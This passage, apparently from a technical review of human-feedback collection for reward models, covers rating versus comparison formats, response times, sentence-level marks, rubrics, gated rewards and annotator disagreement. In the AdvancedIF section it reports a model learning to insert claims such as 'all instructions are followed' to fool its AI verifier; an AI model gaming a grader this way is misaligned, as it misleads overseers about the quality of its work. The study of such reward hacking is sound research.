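The best rating-trained model and the best comparison-trained model scored about the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. Training on plain comparisons, without preference strength, scored 91.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including strength. Training on ratings first and comparisons second scored 93.7, better than either alone, while the reverse order scored 92.2. When the second stage used comparisons derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, so the direct comparisons seem to have added information the ratings lacked. Annotators consistently preferred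 one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

These differences are small relative to the test's precision, since a score of 93 on 2,985 pairs has a margin of error of about a point. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each reward model, so luck may have raised any of the scores. When it removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the best model, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, so a lead of 0.3 points means little. The datasets weren't exactly matched either, because the comparison-trained models learned from 6,766 pairs after all the discards, while the ratings covered about 10,000. The result supports treating the two formats as roughly equal. It gives weaker support for choosing weighting over margins, which one benchmark can't settle.

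Using preference strength in training made even less difference to the finished language models. The team adapted DPO to use the plain, margin and weighted losses and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the resulting models. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of nearly 3 points.

Collecting comparisons directly made a larger difference. With plain DPO, the model trained on direct comparisons beat the one trained on comparisons derived from ratings by 52.8 to 47.7 on Arena Hard and by 40.4 to 32.6 on AlpacaEval, another test in which the judge compares two responses. On MT Bench, where the judge scores each response from 1 to 10, it led by only 8.66 to 8.61. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which comparison-trained models did best when the evaluator also compared. One pair of models can't establish the pattern, but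 developers have reason not to rely on the two larger leads alone.

### What HelpSteer3-Preference changed

In 2025, NVIDIA extended the dataset from 9,125 pairs to 40,476, using responses from 17 models. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged the responses. Those judging science had relevant degrees, those judging code had worked as software engineers, and those judging the 13 languages other than English were fluent in them. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models. The team released the pairs that averaged zero so other researchers could study them, but still didn't train on them. It kept the weighted loss because of the 2024 result.

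The team also stopped using RewardBench. The best models scored above 95% on it, and the team had found giveaways in it, such as correct and incorrect answers being formatted differently in some mathematics problems. This further weakens the 2024 comparison, which relied on RewardBench. The team replaced it with RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot subtle errors and ignore style, and JudgeBench, which tests whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

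| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Its general, science and coding parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Its multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |

Training on parts of the new data gave the best results. Training on all of it, more than four times as much data as before, barely improved on the old dataset. Wang and colleagues link this to style, because length affected the scores of the reward model trained on the English parts much more than those of the multilingual one. The weighted loss could also contribute, though no experiment has tested this. If one vendor's annotators say "better" where another's would say "slightly better", their pairs get twice the weight for the same difference in quality.

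### Response time and stated confidence

A developer can measure how long annotators take without asking them anything extra. In many psychological experiments, people choose faster when their preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on the usual explanation, the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other, and the evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate $v$ that grows with the difference in value. In the simplest version, with the boundaries at a distance $a$ from the start,

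$$P(\text{better option}) = \sigma(2av), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With $a$ = 1 and time in arbitrary units, a person with a drift of 0.5 picks the better option in 73% of choices and takes 0.92 units on average. At a drift of 2, they pick it in 98% of choices and take 0.48 units, and at a drift of 4, they pick it almost always and take 0.25 units. Raising the drift from 2 to 4 therefore hardly changes the choices but cuts the response time by about half. This is why response times can help most when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports from theory and experiments.

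With text, however, annotators spend much of their time reading. Two long essays with an obvious winner can take longer than two short jokes of equal quality, and some people just work quickly. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare response times only within groups, such as one annotator's judgments of texts of similar complexity, and use only their order. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest, and puts an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero last. Training then makes this ranking probable:

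$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{j} \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1+\sum_{k \ge j} e^{\Delta_k}}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the score gap in the $j$-th fastest comparison and the 1 stands for the imaginary one. If the faster of two comparisons has a gap of 1.7 and the slower a gap of 0.5, the ranking has a probability of 0.42. With the gaps swapped, it falls to 0.17, so training favors larger gaps for faster choices. With one comparison in the group, the formula is plain Bradley–Terry.

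On artificial data, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match plain Bradley–Terry. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit, so the gain came from the times. But these times were simulated, some with a drift-diffusion model, and the test on language models used agreement between annotators instead of time. The experiments show that the method can use a good signal of preference strength, but not whether the time real annotators spend on model responses is such a signal.

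Stated confidence has a different problem, because people can be sure about a small difference and unsure about a large one. An annotator can be certain that the carpet response without the typo is slightly better. Someone comparing two conflicting replies about a drug may be sure that one of them is dangerous without knowing which. Meta's lowest level, "negligibly better / unsure", uses one label for both a small difference and uncertainty about which response is better. Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to a person's preference, as it did in the New York tagging task when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions. Kaufmann and colleagues cite people's difficulty in judging their own minds as one reason to look for indirect signals.

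Stated strength carries some information. Meta's safety reward model picked the response annotators preferred in 94.3% of safety comparisons they had marked "significantly better", 76.3% of those marked "better", 65.7% of those marked "slightly better" and 55.3% of those at the lowest level. Annotators also agreed with each other more when the difference between responses was clearer. Both findings suggest that the levels reflect how easy a choice is. They are weaker evidence of how much the outcome matters to anyone, since even a typo can make a choice easy.

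## Collecting more than a verdict: attributes, corrections and reasons

Suppose a user who mentions having a cat asks which two houseplants would survive in a dark hallway and how often to water them. One response reads: "Houseplants were all the rage in Victorian times. A cast-iron plant needs very little light and is safe for cats. A snake plant needs very little light too, and is just as safe." A second response says only that plants can't live in the dark. Most annotators would pick the first, and many would call it much better. But snake plants are poisonous to cats, the opening sentence is irrelevant, and the response omits watering. A comparison rewards these faults along with the good advice, and a strong preference rewards them more.

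Developers can ask annotators for more than this:

| Form of feedback | What the annotator records about the houseplant response | What the developer can train on |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores | Correctness 2 out of 5, helpfulness 3, verbosity 3 | A number for each attribute |
| Marks on the text | First sentence irrelevant, third sentence false, watering missing | A reward for each sentence and type of error |
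| Rules | Breaks "stay on topic" | The probability that a response breaks a given rule |
| Correction | A new version without the Victorians, with a parlor palm in place of the snake plant and a line on watering | An extra comparison, or an example to imitate |
| Written critique | "Snake plants are poisonous to cats, and it never mentions watering" | Text that teaches a model to judge responses |
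| Rubric | Two plants: yes. Both tolerate shade: yes. Both safe for cats: no. Watering explained: no | The share of criteria met, or a single pass or fail |

### Scores for separate attributes

The simplest way to learn more from annotators is to ask for several ratings of each response instead of one. NVIDIA's annotators scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a reward model can learn to predict all five. A developer can later give correctness more weight without buying new labels.

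Each response then needs five judgments, and each scale has the usual problems of ratings. The five scores may also overlap, since someone who likes a response may rate it higher on every attribute. In NVIDIA's own test, a reward model trained on all five attributes did no better than one trained on helpfulness alone. Attribute scores also don't show where a fault is. A developer who sees a 2 for correctness knows that something in the houseplant response is wrong, but not that the problem is the snake plant.

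### Marks on particular sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark where faults occurred in answers to questions based on supplied passages. Annotators marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support. They also noted any information missing from the response as a whole. They didn't have to check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so a false claim there would be recorded only as irrelevant.

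The team trained one reward model for each type of error. During reinforcement learning, each reward arrives at the end of the segment it concerns, and the total (before the usual penalty for drifting from the original model) is

$$\sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(x,y,j)$$

where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the reward for error type $k$ in segment $j$ and $w_k$ is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose the factuality model gives the second houseplant sentence +0.5 and the third −0.5. Training can then discourage the claim about snake plants without discouraging the one about cast-iron plants. With a single reward after the last word, only a large number of samples can reveal which sentence was at fault.

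Marking up the response to one question took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65. For the same time and money, annotators could compare four responses to the question, which gives six pairs. In earlier work, writing a full answer took about 15 minutes. Annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained an error, and better than they did on comparisons. The team therefore extended the marks to whole sentences or clauses.

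The resulting model did better on every type of error than models trained on comparisons or demonstrations, in both automatic and human evaluations. The separate reward models conflicted with one another, so the weights assigned to them changed the model's behavior.

In another experiment, the team tested the effect of location alone. A classifier scored the text's toxicity from 0 to 1 after each sentence, and the sentence's reward was the drop in that score. If the score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third, the second sentence gets −0.55 and the third gets +0.05. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the same total as a single reward for the whole text, so they add only information about where the toxicity arose. Training with them reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while training with a single reward reduced it to 0.130. However,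 the same classifier supplied the rewards and measured the result, and no annotators took part. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

### One rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. The paper breaks good behavior down into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". An annotator saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then said whether it had. A single reward model took a conversation and a rule and predicted whether Sparrow had broken that rule. Other annotators compared responses in the ordinary way, and Sparrow was trained on both signals with reinforcement learning.

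After training, Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of people's attempts to make it do so, much less often than earlier versions, and people also preferred its responses. The method gives the developer a failure rate for each rule and lets annotators concentrate on one rule at a time. Writing the rules required research on harmful language and advice from a legal expert. Annotators still sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, partly because some rules were vague and people lacked the knowledge to check claims.

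A fixed set of rules also misses anything its writers didn't think of. Sparrow's rules required it to stay on topic, which rules out the remark about the Victorians, but such rules are unlikely to mention cats and snake plants. For factual claims, the team showed annotators the web pages that Sparrow had used. This evidence supported Sparrow's responses to factual questions 78% of the time.

### Corrections and written critiques

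An annotator can also fix a fault instead of describing it. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta had annotators edit some of the responses they had chosen. Ranking the edited response over the chosen one, and the chosen one over the rejected one, yields three pairs from one task instead of one. The pair of edited and chosen responses is especially informative because the two differ only in what the annotator changed. In the houseplant example, this pair would train a reward model to prefer the parlor palm to the snake plant in otherwise similar text. A developer can also use the edited response as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning.

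The order is correct only if every edit is an improvement. An annotator who doesn't know about snake plants will leave that sentence alone and perhaps polish its wording, and the data will then favor a better-worded version of the same mistake. Edited text is also less on-policy, since the model might never have written it. Editing should take less than the 15 minutes needed to write a whole answer, but it takes longer than clicking on a preference. Meta's use of the method shows that the company considered it worth paying for, which is weaker evidence than an experiment with and without the edits.

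Written critiques are the most open form of feedback. Annotators can describe faults that no scale or rule covers, but a developer has to turn the text into something a model can learn from. One way is to extract general criteria. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), three engineers explained their choices on 30 samples from each dataset, and a language model condensed the explanations into criteria for the whole dataset. Another way is to train a judge to write the critique before its verdict, as Meta did in a 2025 study of rubrics where annotators justified each yes or no in writing. The judge learned from the justifications and the verdicts together, so the study doesn't show how much the justifications added.

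### What a rubric changes

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to one prompt. An expert writes the criteria instead of judging individual responses, and a language model checks as many responses against them as training requires. Rubrics also ease the problem of on-policy data, because a criterion such as "both plants are safe for cats" still applies to responses from later models, while a comparison covers only the two responses the annotator saw.

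Criteria can carry different weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (something a response should avoid). In HealthBench, a test built from health conversations and described in *Rubricon* (2026), physicians write the criteria and weight them by importance.

General criteria would take much less expert time, since experts would have to write them only once, but they don't always work. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, general criteria written by people picked the preferred research report only about as often as chance. Writing criteria for each prompt takes a lot of expert time. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, a number chosen after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32.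 Rubrics with fewer criteria missed core content, and those with more drew attention to minor details.

### A rubric study from criteria to trained model

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) presents a test and a training method for following complicated instructions. For the test, experts at the data vendor Surge wrote the prompts for 1,645 conversations, along with up to 20 criteria for each. The same person wrote the final request and its criteria, so unlike InstructGPT's annotators, nobody had to guess what the writer wanted. The team kept only requests that made a model fail.

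In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by walking time, with each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. The response meets six of the rubric's seven criteria, but its headers are only bold. It fails the test because a response must meet every criterion to pass.

Training required far more rubrics and verdicts than experts could write, so the team trained two models to supply them. The first model writes rubrics, and fine-tuning it on thousands of expert rubrics raised the F1 score for how well its criteria matched the experts' from 0.639 to 0.790. The second, the verifier, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The team first trained it to imitate experts' verdicts and written justifications, then used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the experts' verdicts.

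| Verifier | F1 against experts' verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, before training | 0.515 |
| After imitating experts | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, for reference | 0.723 |

An F1 of 0.728 allows many mistakes, and when a response has to meet every criterion, the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of criteria. Even a verifier that judged 95% of criteria correctly, with independent errors, would get all seven hiking criteria right only about 70% of the time ($0.95^7$).

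Finally, the team trained Llama 4 Maverick itself on human-written prompts, with rubrics from the first model and verdicts from the second. A response scored 1 if it met all its criteria and 0 otherwise. Early on, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier. The team responded by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one requiring a complete last sentence.

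The share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. On MultiChallenge, which also uses human-written rubrics, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. On IFEval, where a program can check whether a response followed the instructions, it rose only from 89.9 to 90.0. IFEval had little room for improvement, but it was also the only test of the three not graded by o3-mini. Part of the gain on the other two could therefore come from learning what AI verifiers accept. A model also wrote the training rubrics, so the results support the method as a whole but don't isolate the value of expert criteria.

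Other studies report closer agreement between AI graders and experts. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), one grader reached a kappa of 0.76 on 940 criteria. Training with stronger graders generally produced better models, but the gains leveled off. In *RubricsTree* (2026), AI evaluation of health advice reached a kappa of 0.787 with a panel of six experts when it used yes-or-no criteria, compared with 0.431 when it used a set of general principles. Even a grader that matches experts on every criterion can score the wrong response higher if the criteria leave out what matters.

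### Who should choose the criteria

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested whether language models can choose criteria as well as people can. They selected 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences from existing datasets. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists and removed anything subjective or inessential. AI judges then picked a response with no rubric, with one of their own, or with the human one. The table shows how often four of them picked the response that people had preferred, in percent:

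| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The figures in the first column are so low because the team chose pairs that mislead a superficial judge, such as those where the rejected response was at least one and a half times as long as the chosen one. The gap of 22 to 28 points between a judge's own rubric and the human one is therefore likely to be smaller on ordinary pairs.

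In one failure, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored a response that made up a rate of 3%. Gemini 3 Flash got about 57% right however many rubrics it generated, but 75% with only two human criteria per prompt and 85% with eight.

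The gap may not last. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), published three months later, attributes it to models writing criteria that describe a good response rather than distinguish between two responses. With an improved method, an open model's rubrics reached 82.8% on the same benchmark, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics.

Criteria may also capture some kinds of preference better than others. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) checked how many of the experts' criteria a generated rubric covered. On prompts with explicit instructions, accuracy in picking the preferred response was 37% with rubrics that covered none of the experts' criteria and 72% with rubrics that covered three. On ordinary chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many the rubrics covered. One explanation is that an instruction such as "list five hikes" already contains most of the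 standard for a good response, while a conversational question leaves more to taste. The RubricBench team acknowledges that yes-or-no checks may miss the nuances of creative writing, and its reviewers removed the subjective criteria.

### Scoring each response, then comparing

A developer can collect several of these forms in one task. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe how the Chinese platform RedNote does this for its AI search assistant. The annotator sees the user's query, an analysis of what the user wants, the retrieved sources and the candidate responses. The annotator first scores each response separately on minimum requirements, such as factual grounding, safety and format, and then compares the responses side by side for overall preference. The houseplant response would fail on factual grounding but still win its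 comparison, and the developer would have a record of both results.

RedNote also divides its annotators into two groups. One group sees only the query and the answer, as a user would. The other also sees the reward system's reasoning and citations, which make subtle errors easier to catch but could lead annotators to trust the system too much, much as GPT-4's suggestions drew annotators toward its tags in the New York experiment. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups. This is expensive, but comparing the groups helps measure how AI assistance influences annotators.

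The team used the labels to calibrate a set of AI judges and simple programs, each scoring one quality. Together, these matched people's rankings on 86% of 2,800 pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 72% for a rubric method modeled on AdvancedIF. The team then trained the search assistant using the scores as rewards. In a live test, the share of answers on which users spent more than five seconds rose by 1.03%, and immediate repeat searches fell by 2.81%.

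### Is an overall preference a weighted sum?

Anyone who collects several scores has to combine them for training, usually with a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k s_k$. This assumes that people trade qualities off at a fixed rate, so that enough of one can always make up for a lack of another.

The houseplant rubric shows where this goes wrong. With equal weights, a response that meets every criterion except safety for cats scores 0.75. One that names a single safe, shade-loving plant but omits watering instructions scores 0.5, yet a cat owner would surely prefer it. Giving safety three times the weight of each other criterion lowers the unsafe response to 0.5 and raises the safe one to 0.67. But if the rubric gains ten minor criteria on tone and layout, and only the unsafe response meets them, it scores 0.81 and the safe one 0.25.

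RedNote's answer is to multiply. With $s_i$ for the $m$ minimum requirements and $s'_k$ for the other qualities, all between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m} \times \frac{\sum_k w_k s'_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The first factor acts as a gate. It equals 1 if every requirement is met, and the reward is then a weighted average of the other qualities. The constant $\delta$, which the team set to 0.01, keeps training stable when a score is zero.

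The gate penalizes a single failure less when there are more requirements. With one requirement, a complete failure cuts the reward by 99%. RedNote lists nine, and if all nine enter the formula, failing one of them completely cuts the reward by only 40%. A response that fails one requirement but scores 0.9 on everything else would then earn 0.54, more than a faultless but dull response that scores 0.5.

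In the team's comparison, the model trained with the gated reward did better than one trained with a plain weighted sum on six of seven groups of scores. Its largest lead was in the use of evidence (0.71 against 0.59), and it did slightly worse on basic answer quality. The scores came from the same reward system that trained both models. The team says that training with the weighted sum sometimes made answers more appealing but less reliable. By the end, however, that model had improved on its starting point in all three groups of minimum requirements. The live test compared the gated model only with the version before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the gate was responsible for the results.

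In a similar comparison, AdvancedIF reports a final score of 58.1 from rewarding only responses that met every criterion, and 53.6 from rewarding the share of criteria met. The paper also lists 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two, although the three results behind that figure average 52.8. The test passes only responses that meet every criterion, so it favors the reward that uses the same rule.

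Both experiments ask which formula trains a better model by the developer's own standards. To find out whether people's preferences are weighted sums, a researcher would need attribute scores and overall verdicts from the same people on the same pairs. They could fit a weighted sum to some of the verdicts, then check whether a formula with gates or interactions predicts the rest better. RedNote's protocol collects nearly the right data, and its order of tasks helps, because annotators can't adjust their scores to justify a comparison they haven't made yet. (The scores may still influence the comparison.)

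Even if each person did use a weighted sum, people would use different weights. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical users, about how they judge models' outputs. Correctness mattered to 92%, clarity to 59% and fit with their own way of working to 41%. The team also had AI judges compare two models' answers to the same coding problems from the viewpoint of different users. The judges picked GPT-5.1 over a smaller model 3% of the time when playing a beginner and 91% of the time when playing an advanced user. Real beginners may well choose differently, but a reward with one set of weights couldn't satisfy both of these simulated users.

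### Do written reasons explain the choice?

An annotator who writes "I chose this one because it is clearer" may be reporting their actual reason or working one out afterwards. Psychologists have found that people will give reasons for choices they never made, so fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is accurate. In the peeling example from the first comparison of formats, new annotators wrote the explanations, which at best show why those annotators would have made the same choice.

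AI judges write down their reasoning, so it is easy to see when their verdicts don't follow from the criteria. In one RubricBench case, a judge noted that a response failed the requirement for complete code, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another, both responses met every criterion, and the judge added a new consideration to choose between them. A model trained on people's explanations could learn to do the same if the explanations don't match the verdicts.

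If someone writes criteria before seeing the responses, they can't have made up those criteria to justify a choice afterward. When the criteria also predict other people's choices, as the human rubrics in RubricBench did, they probably capture something that affected those choices. On ordinary chat, covering more of the experts' criteria made no difference to accuracy, so there is less reason to believe that people act on the criteria they write down.

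A developer can test a stated reason with a correction. If an annotator says they rejected a response because it called snake plants safe for cats, the developer can fix only that sentence and ask another group to repeat the comparison. If the corrected response still loses as often, the stated reason didn't decide the choice for most people. The critique may still be worth training on, because a model can learn from it that snake plants are poisonous to cats even if that isn't why the annotator rejected the response.

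## Disagreement between annotators

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for "a quick chicken dinner". One response is a four-line recipe that requires simmering the chicken in white wine for an hour. The other fills a page, but the dish takes 15 minutes to make, and the response ends with a note that using chickpeas instead would avoid killing a chicken. Two annotators could pick different responses for at least four reasons, each with its own remedy.

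| Cause | How it could arise here | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator misread the hour as ten minutes | Correct the label, or collect more judgments to outweigh it |
| Ambiguous prompt | "Quick" could mean quick to cook or quick to read | State the intended meaning, or train the model to ask or to cover both |
| Different readings of the criterion | One annotator thinks "helpful" means doing only what the user asked, and another thinks it includes useful extras | Rewrite the instructions, or split the question in two |
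| Different values | One annotator avoids alcohol, and another dislikes being lectured about meat | Keep both labels and a record of who gave them, and decide whose preference the model should follow |

Retraining annotators can fix errors and inconsistent readings of the instructions, but when annotators disagree because their values differ, it only hides the difference. For example, an annotator who avoids alcohol can learn to ignore the wine in a recipe when rating it. The labels will then agree, but users who avoid alcohol will still get recipes that contain wine.

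*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation from random variation, and a model can learn only the systematic kind. The sources can interact, as when people from different groups read the same ambiguous phrase differently. The task format also affects which items annotators disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students disagreed about largely different items when they rated responses than when they compared them.

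Labels alone often don't reveal why annotators disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can distinguish lasting differences between people from cases where annotators had no preference but were forced to choose. A tie option can help, and asking the same people again can expose errors, though people also change their answers for other reasons.

### What annotators disagree about

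Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

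The researchers developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each to check that they could apply the list consistently, and their kappa was just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
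| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise wrong responses | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as a robust server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Responses to another prompt differed in verbosity. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model answered in 356 words and another in 53.

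Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports this less directly than it seems to, because no row counts annotators' errors. The last row counts mistakes in the *responses*, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs. Most pairs differ in length or format, so a reader could find a sensible reason for a disagreement even if an annotator had clicked the wrong button. The style categories also cover more than one of the causes in the recipe example. Two people may disagree about a long answer because they have different tastes or because they interpret the instructions differently.

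The counts show that disagreement is too common, and too often intelligible, for developers to assume that it is all noise, yet standard reward models are trained roughly as if it were. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models either on majority labels or on every annotator's label. Both kinds of model gave the two responses about as large a score gap on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed. The size of the gap didn't help identify the divided pairs either. On MultiPref, its AUROC for detecting them was 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

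They instead trained a reward model to predict an average score and a standard deviation for each response, which together give an average and a standard deviation for the difference between two responses' scores. The model treats a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a larger difference of up to 1.5 points in either direction as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a significant one. Suppose the average difference is 0.4 in favor of A. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 63% of people will call a tie and nearly all the rest will slightly prefer A. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 48% will prefer A, 33% will prefer B and 19% will call a tie. A reward model that predicts only a single score for each response would give the same gap of 0.4 in both cases.

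This method raised detection to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without making the model worse at predicting which response annotators preferred. A related model that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The scores are modest, but the models make it possible to find pairs that annotators are likely to disagree on without paying several people to judge every pair.

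Evaluations can also penalize models for asking users to clarify ambiguous prompts, which is a sensible way to handle disagreement. The team used the last of these models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. In six cases, one of the models being evaluated had asked the user what an ambiguous prompt meant, and the judge preferred the other model's response in five of them. When the disagreement was over whether to comply with a request, the judge always preferred the response that complied.

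### Which people prefer what

To find out whether disagreement follows lasting differences between people, a researcher needs to know who gave each label. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants first described their backgrounds, values and views on how a language model should behave. They then had up to six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived.

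Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message in about 50 words or fewer, to limit the effect of length on people's preferences. Participants rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Afterward, they rated how well it did on qualities like factuality and safety and how much each quality mattered to their choice, and wrote comments. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses.

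In the survey, people largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, giving them average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. These general opinions correlated only weakly with the reasons people gave for choosing a particular response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain this. A developer who wants to know what people prefer therefore can't rely on the survey alone.

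Participants' backgrounds somewhat affected which topics they raised, though every topic included messages from a varied group. Letting participants choose topics makes the conversations realistic but complicates comparisons between groups. If one group asks more about abortion and another more about cooking, a difference in their average scores may come from the topics. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

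Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, avoided the problem with topics by drawing everyone's items from the same pool of 1,761 responses to prompts related to gender. A small model without safety filtering wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 participants each rated five responses on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and their ratings on a given quality differed by at least one point 85% of the time.

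The researchers tested whether these differences followed people's backgrounds:

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
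| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

The paper describes the first row as men rating responses "18% less toxic", but the figure is a difference in odds. If half of women agree that a response is toxic, 18% lower odds mean that about 45% of men do. Likewise, a 44% increase in the odds would take a group from 50% to 59%. The effects are smaller than the percentages suggest, but most of these effects are still unlikely to be due to chance. The regressions tested 70 differences, and six were significant at the 1% level, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness is less certain, because it was significant only at the 5% level. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any quality.

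Agreement within groups was also low. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each gender, political and ethnic group the researchers compared, so a person's group is a fairly weak predictor of how they will rate a given response.

### Does training on every rating help?

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score their responses. Models trained on women's ratings gave slightly less toxic responses than models trained on the same number of men's ratings, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

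How the researchers combined ratings made a larger difference. The last column shows approximate numbers of toxicity labels, inferred from the paper's description because it doesn't list the size of each training set.

| Labels kept | Change in toxicity | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 | 1,761 |
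| One person's rating, ignoring the rest | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 | About 260 |

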